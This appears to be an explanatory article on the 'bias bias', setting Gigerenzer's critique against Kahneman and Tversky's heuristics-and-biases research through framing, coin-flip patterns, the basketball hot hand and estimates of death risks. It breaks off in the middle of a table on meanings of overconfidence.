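# The "bias bias": why identifying a bias does not by itself show that a choice is irrational

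## What a cognitive bias is, and what the "bias bias" means

A cognitive bias is a systematic difference between people's judgments or choices and a stated benchmark, such as a law of probability or a measured fact. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have named well over a hundred biases, and governments have drawn on the list when designing policy. Many writers treat naming a bias as proof that a choice was irrational. Critics call this readiness to find fault the "bias bias". They disagree with the field about how much a researcher has established by showing that people depart from a rule.

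A patient with serious heart disease asks a surgeon about a risky operation. The surgeon can say that five years after surgery 90% of patients are alive, or that 10% are dead. Both answers give the same information, but more people agree to a procedure when they hear the survival figure. Psychologists call this a framing effect. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) describes two interpretations of it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* (2008) brought the subject into government, concluded that people tend to be "somewhat mindless, passive decision makers". Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, thinks the patients are sensibly listening for a hint of what the doctor would advise. Both sides accept that wording affects patients' choices, but that finding alone doesn't establish whether a patient who agrees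 on hearing "90% alive" has made a mistake.

### Bias, error and benchmark

The technical sense of the word comes from statistics, where the bias of an estimation method is the gap between its average result and the truth:

bias = average estimate − true value

A bias is a systematic error, meaning one that leans in the same direction on average. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is biased. A scale that reads a kilogram high one day and a kilogram low the next is also wrong every day, but it isn't biased, because its errors are random and lean in no particular direction. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, found that psychologists have used "bias" far more loosely, sometimes for a systematic departure from accuracy and sometimes for any error at all.

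The benchmark is the rule or true value against which a researcher scores a judgment. Some benchmarks are facts that anyone can look up, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Others are rules, and a rule needs an argument that it fits the problem in hand. For risky choices the standard economic rule is to maximise expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the largest sum. In symbols, an option that yields outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has the expected utility

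EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where u(x) is the value that the chooser puts on outcome x.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that illustrates the rule. Participants could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, a chance of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A significant majority preferred the seven draws. If both bets pay the same prize, their expected utilities are 0.50 and 0.48 times the value of that prize, so the single draw is better however much the prize is worth. Few people would dispute that benchmark, and departing from it costs only about twenty cents per bet on average for a ten-dollar prize.

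A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores some of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman introduce the idea with the example of judging distance partly by how clear an object looks, since far objects usually look less sharp than near ones. This rule generally works well, but it leads to predictable errors, with people overestimating distances in haze and underestimating them on a clear day.

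### From intuitive statisticians to a catalogue of errors

In the 1960s, psychologists generally thought people had good intuitions about probability. A typical experiment used two bags of poker chips, one 60% red and 40% blue, the other the reverse. Participants watched chips being drawn from one bag and said how sure they were which bag it was. The experimenter compared their answers with Bayes' rule, the law of probability that determines how much evidence should shift a belief. If the bags were equally likely at the start, a sample with four more red chips than blue puts the odds on the mostly red bag at 1.5⁴, about five to one, or 84%. Participants moved in the right direction but not far enough, answering, say, 70%. Researchers called this "conservatism".

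This was a systematic departure from a law of probability, and so a cognitive bias by the definition above. Yet when Peterson and Beach reviewed 110 articles in "Man as an intuitive statistician" (1967), they asked how close people came to probability theory, and concluded that it gave "a good first approximation" to how people draw inferences.

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the article that founded the heuristics-and-biases programme, which uses departures from logic and probability to study the heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that produce them. They proposed that people judge probability by resemblance (the representativeness heuristic) or by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and that people estimate quantities by adjusting, usually too little, from a starting number (anchoring).

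In one experiment, participants read personality sketches supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high in the first condition as in the second, but the two groups of participants gave essentially the same answers. When a sketch was written to contain no relevant information, both groups put the chance that it described an engineer at 50%. In an experiment on anchoring, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin before estimating what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce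 the effect.

Hahn and Harris point out that the neglect of base rates (the proportions of engineers and lawyers) repeats a finding from the poker-chip years, when participants also gave too little weight to the starting probabilities. The same habit makes someone seem to jump to conclusions about a rare disease and seem too hesitant about a common condition. Much of the change between 1967 and 1974 therefore lay in emphasis and in the choice of problems. The newer problems were designed so that an answer would show a violation without researchers having to measure its size.

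Critics have sometimes credited Kahneman and Tversky with a harsher view of human judgment than they published. In their 1974 article, they called heuristics "quite useful" on the first page and "usually effective" in the summary. They also argued that internal consistency alone does not make a set of probability judgments rational, because the judgments must fit everything else the person believes, and they conceded that no simple formal procedure can test for that fit. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), a reply to Gigerenzer, they described their main goal as understanding the processes behind both valid and invalid judgments. They studied errors much as vision researchers study illusions. They added that only two of the twelve biases in the 1974 article involved probabilities for single events, which Gigerenzer objected to on philosophical grounds, and that they had scored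 many of the others against measured facts. But they also admitted that the study of errors, which began as a method, became "a significant part of the message".

Gigerenzer (1996) replied to them the same year in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, arguing that the real issue was needlessly narrow standards of good reasoning, together with heuristics defined so loosely that they could explain anything. In his later memoir of the quarrel, *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) adds that when people's judgments departed from the norm, the programme always blamed the mind and never the norm. He also quotes its founders calling people's intuitions "indefensible" and "ludicrous", but those words come from a 1971 article about research psychologists who trusted small samples too much, not about people in general. His complaint about the norm is harder to dismiss, because in most of the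 famous experiments researchers fixed the rule in advance and evaluated only the participants.

Behavioural economics, which brings psychological findings into economic models, built on the later, darker view. Economists had long assumed that people choose as expected utility theory prescribes, so a list of departures from the theory was what reformers needed. *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) lists twenty-two in a single sentence that ends "and more". By 2018, Wikipedia listed about 175 biases, on Gigerenzer's count. Some of that growth is relabelling. In 2004, the psychologists Joachim Krueger and David Funder complained that their colleagues kept rediscovering old biases under new names, and that the list contained opposites, such as overestimating and underestimating how many other people share one's views.

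Conlisk's items also rest on benchmarks of very different standing:

| Item on Conlisk's list | Benchmark behind it |
|---|---|
| Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A | Preferences should be transitive |
| Errors in updating probabilities on new information | Bayes' rule |
| Confidence that outruns the evidence | The share of answers that prove correct |
| Letting money already spent affect a decision | Only future costs and benefits should count |
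| Answers that shift with logically irrelevant changes in the question | Equivalent descriptions should get the same answer |
| Ignoring relevant information | A good judge uses all of it |

An experimenter can check confidence against a count of right and wrong answers. The other rows depend on rules, and the rule in the last row is especially doubtful. Every heuristic ignores information by definition, so under that rule every heuristic counts as a bias before anyone has checked how well it performs.

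### Three meanings of "bias bias"

The phrase "bias bias" first described a fault in how researchers choose statistical forecasting models, not in how ordinary people reason. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, applied it to researchers who favour models with low bias and give little attention to variance, which is how much a model's predictions change from one sample of data to the next. Since prediction error combines squared bias, variance and noise, a modeller who considers only bias can end up with worse forecasts. Such a modeller might trust an elaborate probability model of customers over the rule "anyone who has bought nothing for nine months has left" without testing the two against each other.

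Three years later Gigerenzer cited that article for the term but defined it differently, as the tendency to see systematic biases "even when there is only unsystematic error or no verifiable error at all". He says this happens when researchers overlook how small samples differ from large ones, mistake random error for systematic error, or assume that two logically equivalent statements carry the same information. He also suggests motives, including that researchers in a field devoted to anomalies need to keep finding them. Even if he is right about the motives, whether a particular bias exists depends on the data and the benchmark.

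In its widest sense, the bias bias is the habit of treating the identification of a bias as proof that a choice was irrational. This is the broadest of the three charges because it applies even when the bias is real, and it would still hold if Gigerenzer were wrong about every case he examines.

A real bias can be the right policy, as in medical screening. A doctor who reads mammograms must decide when to call a woman back for further tests. If missing a cancer is fifty times as bad as a needless follow-up, and p is the probability of cancer given the image, calling her back has the higher expected utility whenever 50p > 1 − p, which means whenever p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A doctor who follows this rule will call back many healthy women and miss few sick ones. Compared with the true diagnoses, these decisions are heavily and predictably biased towards "possible cancer", but a doctor without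 that bias would serve patients worse. Hahn and Harris state the general result that the best decision rule is usually biased when the alternatives are not equally likely or when one kind of error is worse than the other.

Litigants have used this reasoning in court. In 1994 a federal jury in Alaska awarded $5.3 billion to fishermen and others whose livelihoods the Exxon Valdez oil spill had damaged. Exxon quietly funded studies of mock juries and then, as Gigerenzer recounts, argued on appeal that jurors are generally incapable of the task the law gives them in such cases. The studies may have found genuine errors, but discrediting the Alaska award would also require showing that this jury made those errors and that they affected the amount.

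### The irrationality argument

The inference matters beyond psychology because it opens a chain of reasoning that ends in policy. Gigerenzer calls the chain the irrationality argument and sets it out in four steps:

1. People's intuitions are systematically biased.
2. The biases persist, as visual illusions do, and education hardly corrects them.
3. They cost people wealth, health or happiness.
4. Governments should therefore steer people towards better choices.

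The favoured way to steer people's choices is the nudge, which changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or changing incentives much. For example, an employer can enrol workers in a pension plan automatically and let them leave.

An opponent reconstructed this position from several writers, not all of whom hold every part of it. Thaler did say that our ability to "de-bias" people is quite limited, and Kahneman wrote in 2011 that the intuitive part of the mind is not readily educable. But the 1974 article makes no case for government action, and it ends with the hope that a better understanding of heuristics and biases could improve judgment. Kahneman and Tversky also insist that people do not fail every problem to which a neglected rule applies, and that rewording a hard problem can make it easy.

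Gigerenzer rejects all three premises, and the evidence on persistence, harm and nudging needs separate assessment. The argument also has a logical gap. It starts from the premise that people are biased, but its conclusion holds only if they are choosing badly. None of the premises establishes that the benchmark was the right one or that the people concerned wanted what they would gain by meeting it.

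### From a deviation to a verdict

Suppose a researcher has found that people's answers differ from a benchmark. To call the behaviour irrational, the researcher also needs the following.

- A benchmark that is right for the problem. For the heart patient, the benchmark is that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Someone has to argue that it still holds when a doctor, who knows more than the patient, has picked the description.
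- An error that is systematic. Scatter, or a quirk of small samples, can look like a lean. Hahn and Harris ask for an average taken over a broad range of cases, because a narrow range can make one habit look like two opposite ones.
- A question that the person understood as the experimenter meant it. A patient who hears "90% alive" as "I would have the operation" has answered a different question from the one on the researcher's sheet.
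- A better method that the person could have used, given the time, information and computing power available. Neither of the surgeon's replies mentions how many patients survive without surgery, so the patient cannot simply calculate the answer.
- Knowledge of what the person wanted. Length of life, freedom from pain and a wish to follow the doctor's advice can each justify a different choice.

When separate groups each see a different version of a problem, the experiment cannot show that any one participant gave inconsistent answers. It can still show that people are disposed to do so. Kahneman and Tversky reasonably compare this to a drug trial, which can show that one medicine works better than another although no patient takes both. But the finding is about people in general, and does not show whether the patient who accepted surgery or the one who declined it made the better choice.

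Some cases meet these demands easily. Kahneman and Tversky imagine a surgeon who tells a patient she is 99% confident that he will recover completely. When she expresses that much confidence, she is right only 75% of the time. If the gap isn't an artefact of how the data were collected, there is little room to dispute that she is making an error. She and the patient both want the number to be accurate and understand what it means, and a record of her past predictions would have given her a better one.

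## Coin flips, the hot hand and wrong benchmarks for chance

Psychologists have diagnosed several famous errors by relying on the undisputed fact that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, whatever the earlier flips were. But a law of probability answers only a precisely defined question, and two questions about the same coin can sound alike and have different answers. A researcher who scores people against the answer to the wrong question will mistake a correct intuition for a bias.

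### HHH or HHT?

Most people think that four coin flips are more likely to include two heads followed by a tail (HHT) somewhere in the sequence than three heads in a row (HHH). Kahneman and Tversky explained such answers by a "law of small numbers", the belief that even a few flips should show the even split between heads and tails that appears reliably only in a long series. HHT seems more likely because it is closer to an even split. They considered this a fallacy because any three particular flips have the same one in eight chance of landing HHH as HHT.

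Four flips can produce sixteen equally likely sequences, few enough to sort by hand:

| Patterns in the sequence | Sequences |
|---|---|
| HHH only | HHHH, THHH |
| Both HHH and HHT | HHHT |
| HHT only | HHTH, HHTT, THHT |
| Neither | HTHH, HTHT, HTTH, HTTT, THTH, THTT, TTHH, TTHT, TTTH, TTTT |

HHT appears in four of the sixteen possible sequences of four flips (25%) and HHH in three (19%), so people who pick HHT as more likely to appear at least once are right. Yet each pattern occurs four times in total, because HHHH contains HHH twice, in flips one to three and in flips two to four. HHH can overlap with itself and HHT can't, so the occurrences of HHH fall in fewer sequences.

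Gigerenzer uses this example to show that researchers counted a sound intuition as a bias. The argument comes from the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren, who proposed in *Perceptions of randomness* (2009) that people see random events in short sequences and hold only a few outcomes in memory, and that their intuitions fit the sequences they actually see.

Waiting times differ too. On average it takes six flips to get two heads in a row. From there, a person waiting for HHT needs only a tail, and extra heads do no harm, so the whole wait averages 6 + 2 = 8 flips. A person waiting for HHH gets one chance. If the next flip is a tail, the wait starts again from nothing. Writing W for the average wait,

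W = 6 + 1 + W/2, which gives W = 14.

People also think that irregular patterns are likelier than regular ones with the same number of heads, and in this sense they are right again. HTTHTH takes 66 flips on average to appear and HTHTHT takes 84. (Gigerenzer prints 64 for the first, but the pattern begins and ends with H, and that small overlap adds two flips.)

Hahn and Warren also devised a bet. In Gigerenzer's version, someone flips a coin 20 times. The player who backs HHHH wins $100 if it appears at least once and pays $100 if HHHT appears at least once. This player loses about $27 a round on average, although the bet sounds fair, because HHHH appears in about 48% of such series and HHHT in about 75%. A four-flip pattern can start at any of 17 places in the series, with a chance of 1/16 at each, so both patterns occur 17/16 times on average. The bet would therefore be fair if the players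 settled up for every occurrence.

### When expecting tails is a mistake

None of this justifies the gambler's fallacy of expecting a tail after three heads in a row. The next flip is equally likely to complete HHHH or HHHT. The long average wait for a run of heads applies to someone starting afresh, and the gambler already has three of them.

Gigerenzer's condition depends on the length of the pattern, k, and the number of flips a person observes, n. When k is smaller than n, a pattern with a switch in it is more likely to appear than an unbroken run. When k equals n, the two are equally likely and the intuition is an error. Part of Kahneman and Tversky's original case therefore stands. They wrote in 1972 that among all the strings of six flips, only HTTHTH looks really random to people. Here k and n are both six, so all 64 strings are equally likely, and anyone who thinks HTTHTH is more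 probable than HHHHHH is wrong.

Yanlong Sun, Ryan Tweney and Hongbin Wang objected in 2010 that Hahn and Warren had taken the betting game out of its context. *Gambler's fallacy, hot hand belief, and the time of patterns* (Sun and Wang, 2010) helps to explain the objection by distinguishing the wait for a pattern's first appearance from the average time between one appearance and the next. Only the first is longer for HHH than for HHT, so the difference depends entirely on where the count starts. After an HHH, there is an even chance of completing another on the next flip. Otherwise the count starts over, and the next HHH takes another 14 flips on average. The average gap is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + 14) = 8 flips, the same as for HHT.

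Hahn and Warren replied in *Why three heads are a better bet than four* (2010), showing that the game does have a winning strategy. They added that they had called the gambler's fallacy only a less gross error than it first appears. In a short *Postscript* (2010), they explained that their result depends on both the finite length of people's experience and the overlapping of patterns. Anyone can check by counting that they are right about the bet, but their critics are right that it doesn't vindicate the gambler. Farmer, Warren and Hahn accept this in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?* (2017), where they still define the fallacy as a mistaken belief. Researchers still disagree about why people hold it.

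The mistake is common where money is at stake. *Small samples and evolution* (Navarrete, Santamaría and Froimovitch, 2015) cites a casino study in which only about 15% of roulette players ignored a streak of six or more when they chose their next bet. Most of the others acted as if the streak had to end or as if it would continue. Both beliefs are false on a fair wheel, but neither makes the next bet worse, because red and black have the same odds whatever came before. The beliefs cost a player money only if they lead to more or larger bets.

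Psychologists have often treated expecting a streak to continue as a fallacy in itself. *Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies*, published in 2025, classes it as one alongside the gambler's fallacy. That is fair for roulette, because the wheel is designed so that one spin does not affect the next. But a basketball player's shots may not be independent, so researchers have to measure whether they are.

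### The 1985 basketball experiment

Players, coaches and fans have long believed in the "hot hand", the idea that a shooter who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested it in 1985. They examined records of professional games, but defenders can crowd a player who keeps scoring, so their main evidence came from a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. Nearly all the players took 100 shots each, from a distance at which they would make about half. They had an incentive to score and changed position after every shot.

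The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. A gap of four percentage points could easily arise by chance, and the three researchers concluded that belief in the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Coaches and players refused to accept this. Some behavioural economists took their refusal as further evidence of the illusion's strength, so nothing the professionals said could count against the conclusion.

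The test assumed that a shooter whose chances never change should do equally well after three hits and after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this intuitive assumption is false, though almost nobody had questioned it for 30 years. In any finite series of independent trials with a fixed chance of success, the proportion of successes on the trials right after a streak of successes is, on average, lower than that chance.

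The four coin flips are enough to show it. Suppose a researcher writes down every flip that comes immediately after two heads, and then works out the share of heads among the flips on the page. Six of the sixteen sequences give the researcher something to write down. (In HTHH and TTHH the two heads come last, so no flip follows them.)

| Sequence | Flips right after HH | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
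| HHHH | H, H | 1 |
| HHHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHTH | T | 0 |
| HHTT | T | 0 |
| THHH | H | 1 |
| THHT | T | 0 |

The six sequences are equally likely, so the researcher should expect a share of

(1 + ½ + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

The coin is fair, and the eight recorded flips together contain four heads and four tails. The shortfall comes from calculating the share of heads in each sequence and then averaging those shares. When a head follows HH, the next flip, if there is one, is also recorded. Heads therefore tend to fall in sequences with more recorded flips, where each flip counts for less in the average. HHHH supplies half of all the recorded heads but only one of the six shares. A tail ends the run, and in three of the six sequences it is the only recorded flip.

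Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky did the equivalent when they calculated a percentage for each player and then averaged the percentages. The size of the distortion depends on the length of the series and of the streak, and it generally shrinks only slowly as the series gets longer. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is still only 35%. The Cornell test had two distortions that added up, because the percentage after three hits comes out too low and the percentage after three misses too high. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that a steady 50% shooter who takes 100 shots should appear to do 8 percentage points *worse* after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players did 4 points better, which is 12 points above the correct benchmark.

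Repeating the calculation with each player's own shooting percentage gave an average effect of 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7 and a 95% interval from about 4 to 22 points. Gigerenzer reports 11 points, a figure that *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (2020) traces to a 2015 version of Miller and Sanjurjo's work. Either effect would be large, since the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) in 2015–16 was 12 points better than the median. Of the 25 players with enough streaks to compare, 19 shot better after hits, five of them by a statistically significant margin. Miller and Sanjurjo also shuffled each player's hits and misses to see what gaps chance alone would produce. This method avoids the distortion and gave much the same result.

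They applied the correction to other shooting tests and found a positive gap each time:

| Shooters | Shots per player | Corrected gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic players, 2013 | 40 | 18 |
| Cornell players, 1985 | about 100 | 13 |
| NBA three-point contest, 28 years | 100 or more | 8 |
| Six players, 1979 | 540 | 7 |
| Eight players, 2014 | over 900 | 4 |

The Olympic players' raw gap of −2 points suggests a hot hand, because a steady shooter should show a gap of −20 in a series of 40 shots. Against a benchmark of zero, the same gap would suggest no hot hand. The table also gives a reason for caution, since the effect gets smaller as the number of shots grows. These were different players in different settings, so the length of the series may not be the cause, but the longest series deserve the most trust and they point to effects of 4 to 7 points. Miller and Sanjurjo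 regard all the estimates as conservative, because making three shots in a row is only a rough sign that a player is hot, and including players who were merely lucky dilutes the measured effect.

They also suggest that the distortion helps the gambler's fallacy persist. Imagine someone who watches coins in short episodes and remembers roughly what share of the flips after a head were also heads in each episode, but forgets how many flips that share was based on. With episodes of three flips, the average share of tails after a head is 7/12, or 58%. The economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos concluded in 2010 that people expect a coin to switch sides about 60% of the time. The two numbers may be close by coincidence, and a belief acquired this way would still be false. But it would come from averaging real experience carelessly, and the 1985 study and two later replications used the same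 kind of averaging.

### Hot hands in real games

People may still misjudge the size of a real hot hand. In the 1985 survey, fans considered an imaginary player who makes half his shots. On average, they estimated that he had a 61% chance of scoring after a hit and 42% after a miss. This 19-point gap after a single shot is larger than any of the corrected gaps above, which all follow three hits or misses in a row.

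Players may judge the hot hand better than fans do. The 1985 study included a betting task, and the researchers concluded that bettors couldn't predict the next shot. But they had tested each bettor separately, which makes a modest ability hard to detect. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets, they found that the hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher on shots that bettors had expected to go in. In one of their own experiments, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each improves after three hits in a row. The rankings agreed fairly well with the results of a shooting test that the players hadn't seen (a correlation of 0.6). Even so, Miller and Sanjurjo think it possible, "perhaps even likely", that professionals sometimes see a hot hand that isn't there.

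Evidence from actual games, which are what fans have in mind, supports their belief in the hot hand much less. Shots in a game are hard to compare because no two are the same. Bocskocsky, Ezekowitz and Stein (2014), in *Heat Check*, used tracking data on 83,000 NBA shots and found that players who had been beating expectations went on to shoot from further away and against tighter defence, so a player could be hot and still miss more often. After adjusting for the difficulty of each shot, they found a small positive effect, according to *Capability and opportunity in hot shooting performance*. But Csapo and Raab (2014), in *Hand down, Man down*, also accounted for defensive pressure and found no effect. They concluded that the shooting figures did not justify the effort defenders were making to force supposedly hot players into harder shots.

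The largest study, *Hot Shots* (Lantis and Nesson, 2019), covers twelve NBA seasons. Lantis and Nesson compared about half a million free throws, which a player takes unguarded from a fixed spot, with two million shots from open play by the same players. They estimated each player's ability from his other games, partly to avoid a distortion similar to the one in the 1985 study. Free throws showed a small hot hand. A player was about 2 percentage points more likely to make one after making the last, and 4.5 percentage points more likely after making four in a row. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, had already found streaks in five seasons of free throws, and suspected that players have better and worse spells, without one success causing the next. Under either explanation, a streak could help a coach decide who should shoot.

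Lantis and Nesson found no hot hand in open play. After three makes in a row, a player was 0.6 percentage points less likely to make the next shot. Players nevertheless behaved as if the hot hand were real. A player who had just scored was more likely to take his team's next shot, and he took it sooner and from farther away. Kobe Bryant was an extreme case. Scientific American reports that in 2007–08 he tried another three-pointer nearly four times as often after making one as after missing one. The team's expected score from its next shot fell by 0.017 points after a make, and by more after longer streaks. This is better evidence of a mistake than anything in the 1985 study, because it measures what players did against what their team was trying to achieve, but the loss is tiny, at less than two points per hundred shots.

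An average over the whole league can hide differences between players. In *The hot hand in the wild*, Pelechrinis and Winston (2022) estimated the difficulty of each shot from factors such as its distance and the position of the nearest defender, then tested whether each of 153 NBA players beat the resulting forecast after a run of makes. Depending on the length of the run, between 24 and 41 players did significantly better than forecast, compared with about eight expected by chance. After three makes in a row, the guard Kemba Walker's shooting percentage was 11 percentage points higher than forecast. The average player fell short of the forecast by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points. When the researchers treated every shot as equally hard, all signs of a hot hand disappeared, so the choice of benchmark again determined the finding. They warn that a player on a streak may just have found a weak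 defender to attack. A coach could still use this, although it isn't what fans mean by getting hot.

More recent work still does not support the fans' version of the hot hand. *An evaluation of the hot-hand hypothesis in the NBA* (2025) reports minimal effects in the 2014–15 season, and worse shooting than usual after a streak of difficult makes. It is reasonable to say that certain players have streaks, but a fan who expects shooting accuracy to jump by 19 percentage points after one basket greatly overestimates the effect.

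Researchers have recently looked for the hot hand in whole teams as well as players, and the same problem of choosing a benchmark arises. In *From streaks to synergies*, Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied six NBA seasons and found that teams won 54.5% of the games that followed a win. They take this as a sign of momentum because they expect any process without memory to give 50%. That benchmark is wrong because some teams are better than others, and good teams supply most of the wins. If half the teams in a league won 65% of their games and half won 35%, with no momentum, the figure after a win would be 0.65² + 0.35², which is also 54.5%. Their other comparison is sounder because they shuffled each team's results within a season, which keeps strong teams strong. Winning streaks of six games occurred about 15% more often in the real seasons than in the shuffled ones, while losing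 streaks of that length were no more common.

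## Random error mistaken for bias in risk estimates and confidence

Random error in people's own answers can also look like bias. Someone who estimates how many people die of asthma each year relies partly on knowledge and partly on a guess that could easily have been higher or lower. Even if these errors are not systematically too high or too low, they can produce a graph on which people seem to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. Gigerenzer argues that psychologists have misread such graphs in research on the risk of dying and on confidence, though his case is stronger for confidence.

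### Tall fathers and tall sons

In the 1880s the British polymath Francis Galton found that the sons of tall or short fathers were, on average, closer to average height than their fathers. He also found that the fathers of tall or short sons were, on average, closer to average height than their sons. The spread of heights was not changing, although the first finding alone would suggest that it was shrinking and the second that it was growing. A man's height depends partly on what he shares with his father and partly on chance. Very tall men are usually tall partly by chance, and their fathers and sons share only the other part. Statisticians call this pattern regression toward the mean.

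The same thing happens with true values (T) and people's estimates of them (E). Two lines can summarise the relation, depending on which quantity is used to predict the other:

slope of estimates on true values = r × sE/sT

slope of true values on estimates = r × sT/sE

Here r is the correlation, which is 1 only when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line. sE and sT are the spreads (standard deviations) of the estimates and the true values. If r is 0.8 and the spreads are equal, both slopes are 0.8. Risks that are truly 10 units above average then get estimates only 8 units above, on average, so people seem to underestimate large risks. But risks that people estimate at 10 units above average are truly only 8 units above, on average, so the same people also seem to overestimate large risks.

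### Estimating causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. As a reference point, they told one group that motor accidents kill 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution kills 1,000. After exclusions, the groups had 39 and 31 members. The estimates below are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few extreme guesses.

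| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, group told about motor accidents | Estimate, group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

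The 39 students in the motor-accident group generally overestimated deaths from causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. Writers on risk have often cited this result as a reason to doubt the public's judgment of technologies such as nuclear power.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, repeated the study with 45 participants in Berlin and plotted the individual answers both by actual deaths and by estimated deaths. On the first fitted curve, participants typically estimated about 45 deaths for causes that killed 10 Germans a year and about 18,000 for causes that killed 100,000. As in 1978, they seemed to overestimate rare risks and underestimate common ones. The second curve suggests the opposite, because causes that participants estimated at 10 deaths killed about 60 people, and those they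 estimated at 100,000 killed about 56,000. Gigerenzer concludes that neither bias exists and that both curves result from noise.

### What noise can and cannot explain

The formulas don't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose that every estimate equals the true figure plus a random error. The errors make the estimates more spread out than the truth. If r is 0.8, sE must be 1.25 times sT, and the slopes are

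estimates on true values: 0.8 × 1.25 = 1

true values on estimates: 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64

Noise in the estimates flattens only the line that predicts true values from estimates. The line on the 1978 graph predicts estimates from true values, and noise alone would leave its slope at 1 because the errors cancel out at each level of true risk. In their appendix, Hertwig and colleagues get two equally flat lines by assuming that estimates and true values have equal spreads. But noisy estimates can have the same spread as the true values only if something else has already compressed them, as in E = 0.8T + error, where E is the estimate and T is the true value. The equal-spread assumption therefore already includes the compression that noise was supposed to explain.

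Errors in the death statistics could flatten the 1978 line, but only if they were enormous, because the figures range from one death a year to 1.7 million. Lichtenstein and colleagues had also left out causes whose numbers fluctuated widely, which makes such large errors less likely.

Their published averages offer a direct check, because averaging over 39 people removes most of the individual scatter. On a logarithmic scale, excluding smallpox because it killed nobody, the slope of estimates on true values is 0.43 and the slope of true values on estimates is 1.81. When one cause was ten times as deadly as another, the students' estimate was typically only 2.7 times as high. When they rated one cause ten times as deadly as another, it was actually about 65 times as deadly, typically. Both results mean that the students underestimated the differences between causes. The reversal that Hertwig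 and colleagues found in individual answers does not appear in these averages.

Something other than noise must therefore have compressed the estimates. Hertwig and colleagues concede that noise did not cause all of the error, and they suggest that people may also avoid very large numbers or shrink uncertain guesses toward an average. Shrinking guesses can be sensible because it can reduce total error. Lichtenstein and colleagues had some evidence against the first suggestion. When students judged how many times more common one English word was than another, their answers rose almost in proportion to the true ratios (a slope of 1.03 on a logarithmic scale). For causes of death, the slope among members of the local League of Women Voters was only 0.70.

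Estimates of the number of deaths also depend heavily on how researchers ask, so how far people overestimate rare risks depends partly on the questionnaire. Changing the reference figure from deaths in motor accidents to deaths by electrocution cut the estimate for botulism from 379 deaths to 88. *Judged Lethality* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1983) compared four formally equivalent ways of asking about deadliness. People ranked the causes in much the same order each time, and fairly accurately, but their absolute estimates varied enormously.

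Errors about particular causes of death are harder to attribute to random error. In 1978 both groups overestimated deaths from tornadoes, floods and accidents, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, asthma and lightning, even after allowing for the general flattening. Across 40 causes, the two groups' deviations from their own curves had a correlation of 0.91. Random errors would not match so closely in separate groups. In another experiment, students judged death in a motor accident to be about 350 times as likely as death from diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4.

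Hertwig and colleagues calculated how often random scatter alone would lead people to pick the less deadly of two causes of death. Their predictions correlated at 0.84 with the actual share of wrong choices. However, they started from participants' average estimates, which already include any error that participants share. Their other results point to a systematic cause. In 199 of 736 comparisons, a majority chose the less common risk, which cannot happen if people know the true frequencies apart from some regression toward the mean. Counts of the cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances correctly predicted 162 of those majority errors, but also predicted 74 that didn't occur.

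It is reasonable to judge how common a cause of death is by recalling deaths among acquaintances. The number of deaths that people recalled from each cause had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the national figures. It also explained their choices better than the number of newspaper mentions did, except in comparisons between cancers. A small circle of acquaintances will mislead people about some causes, but most people have no better record available. The 1978 study therefore found systematic errors, but whether people could have been expected to avoid them is still disputed.

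### Four meanings of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several findings that need not occur together. Collins, in *Overconfident about overconfidence*, gives examples that show how much they differ, and two of them appear in this table:

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Answers given with 100% confidence are right 90% of the time |
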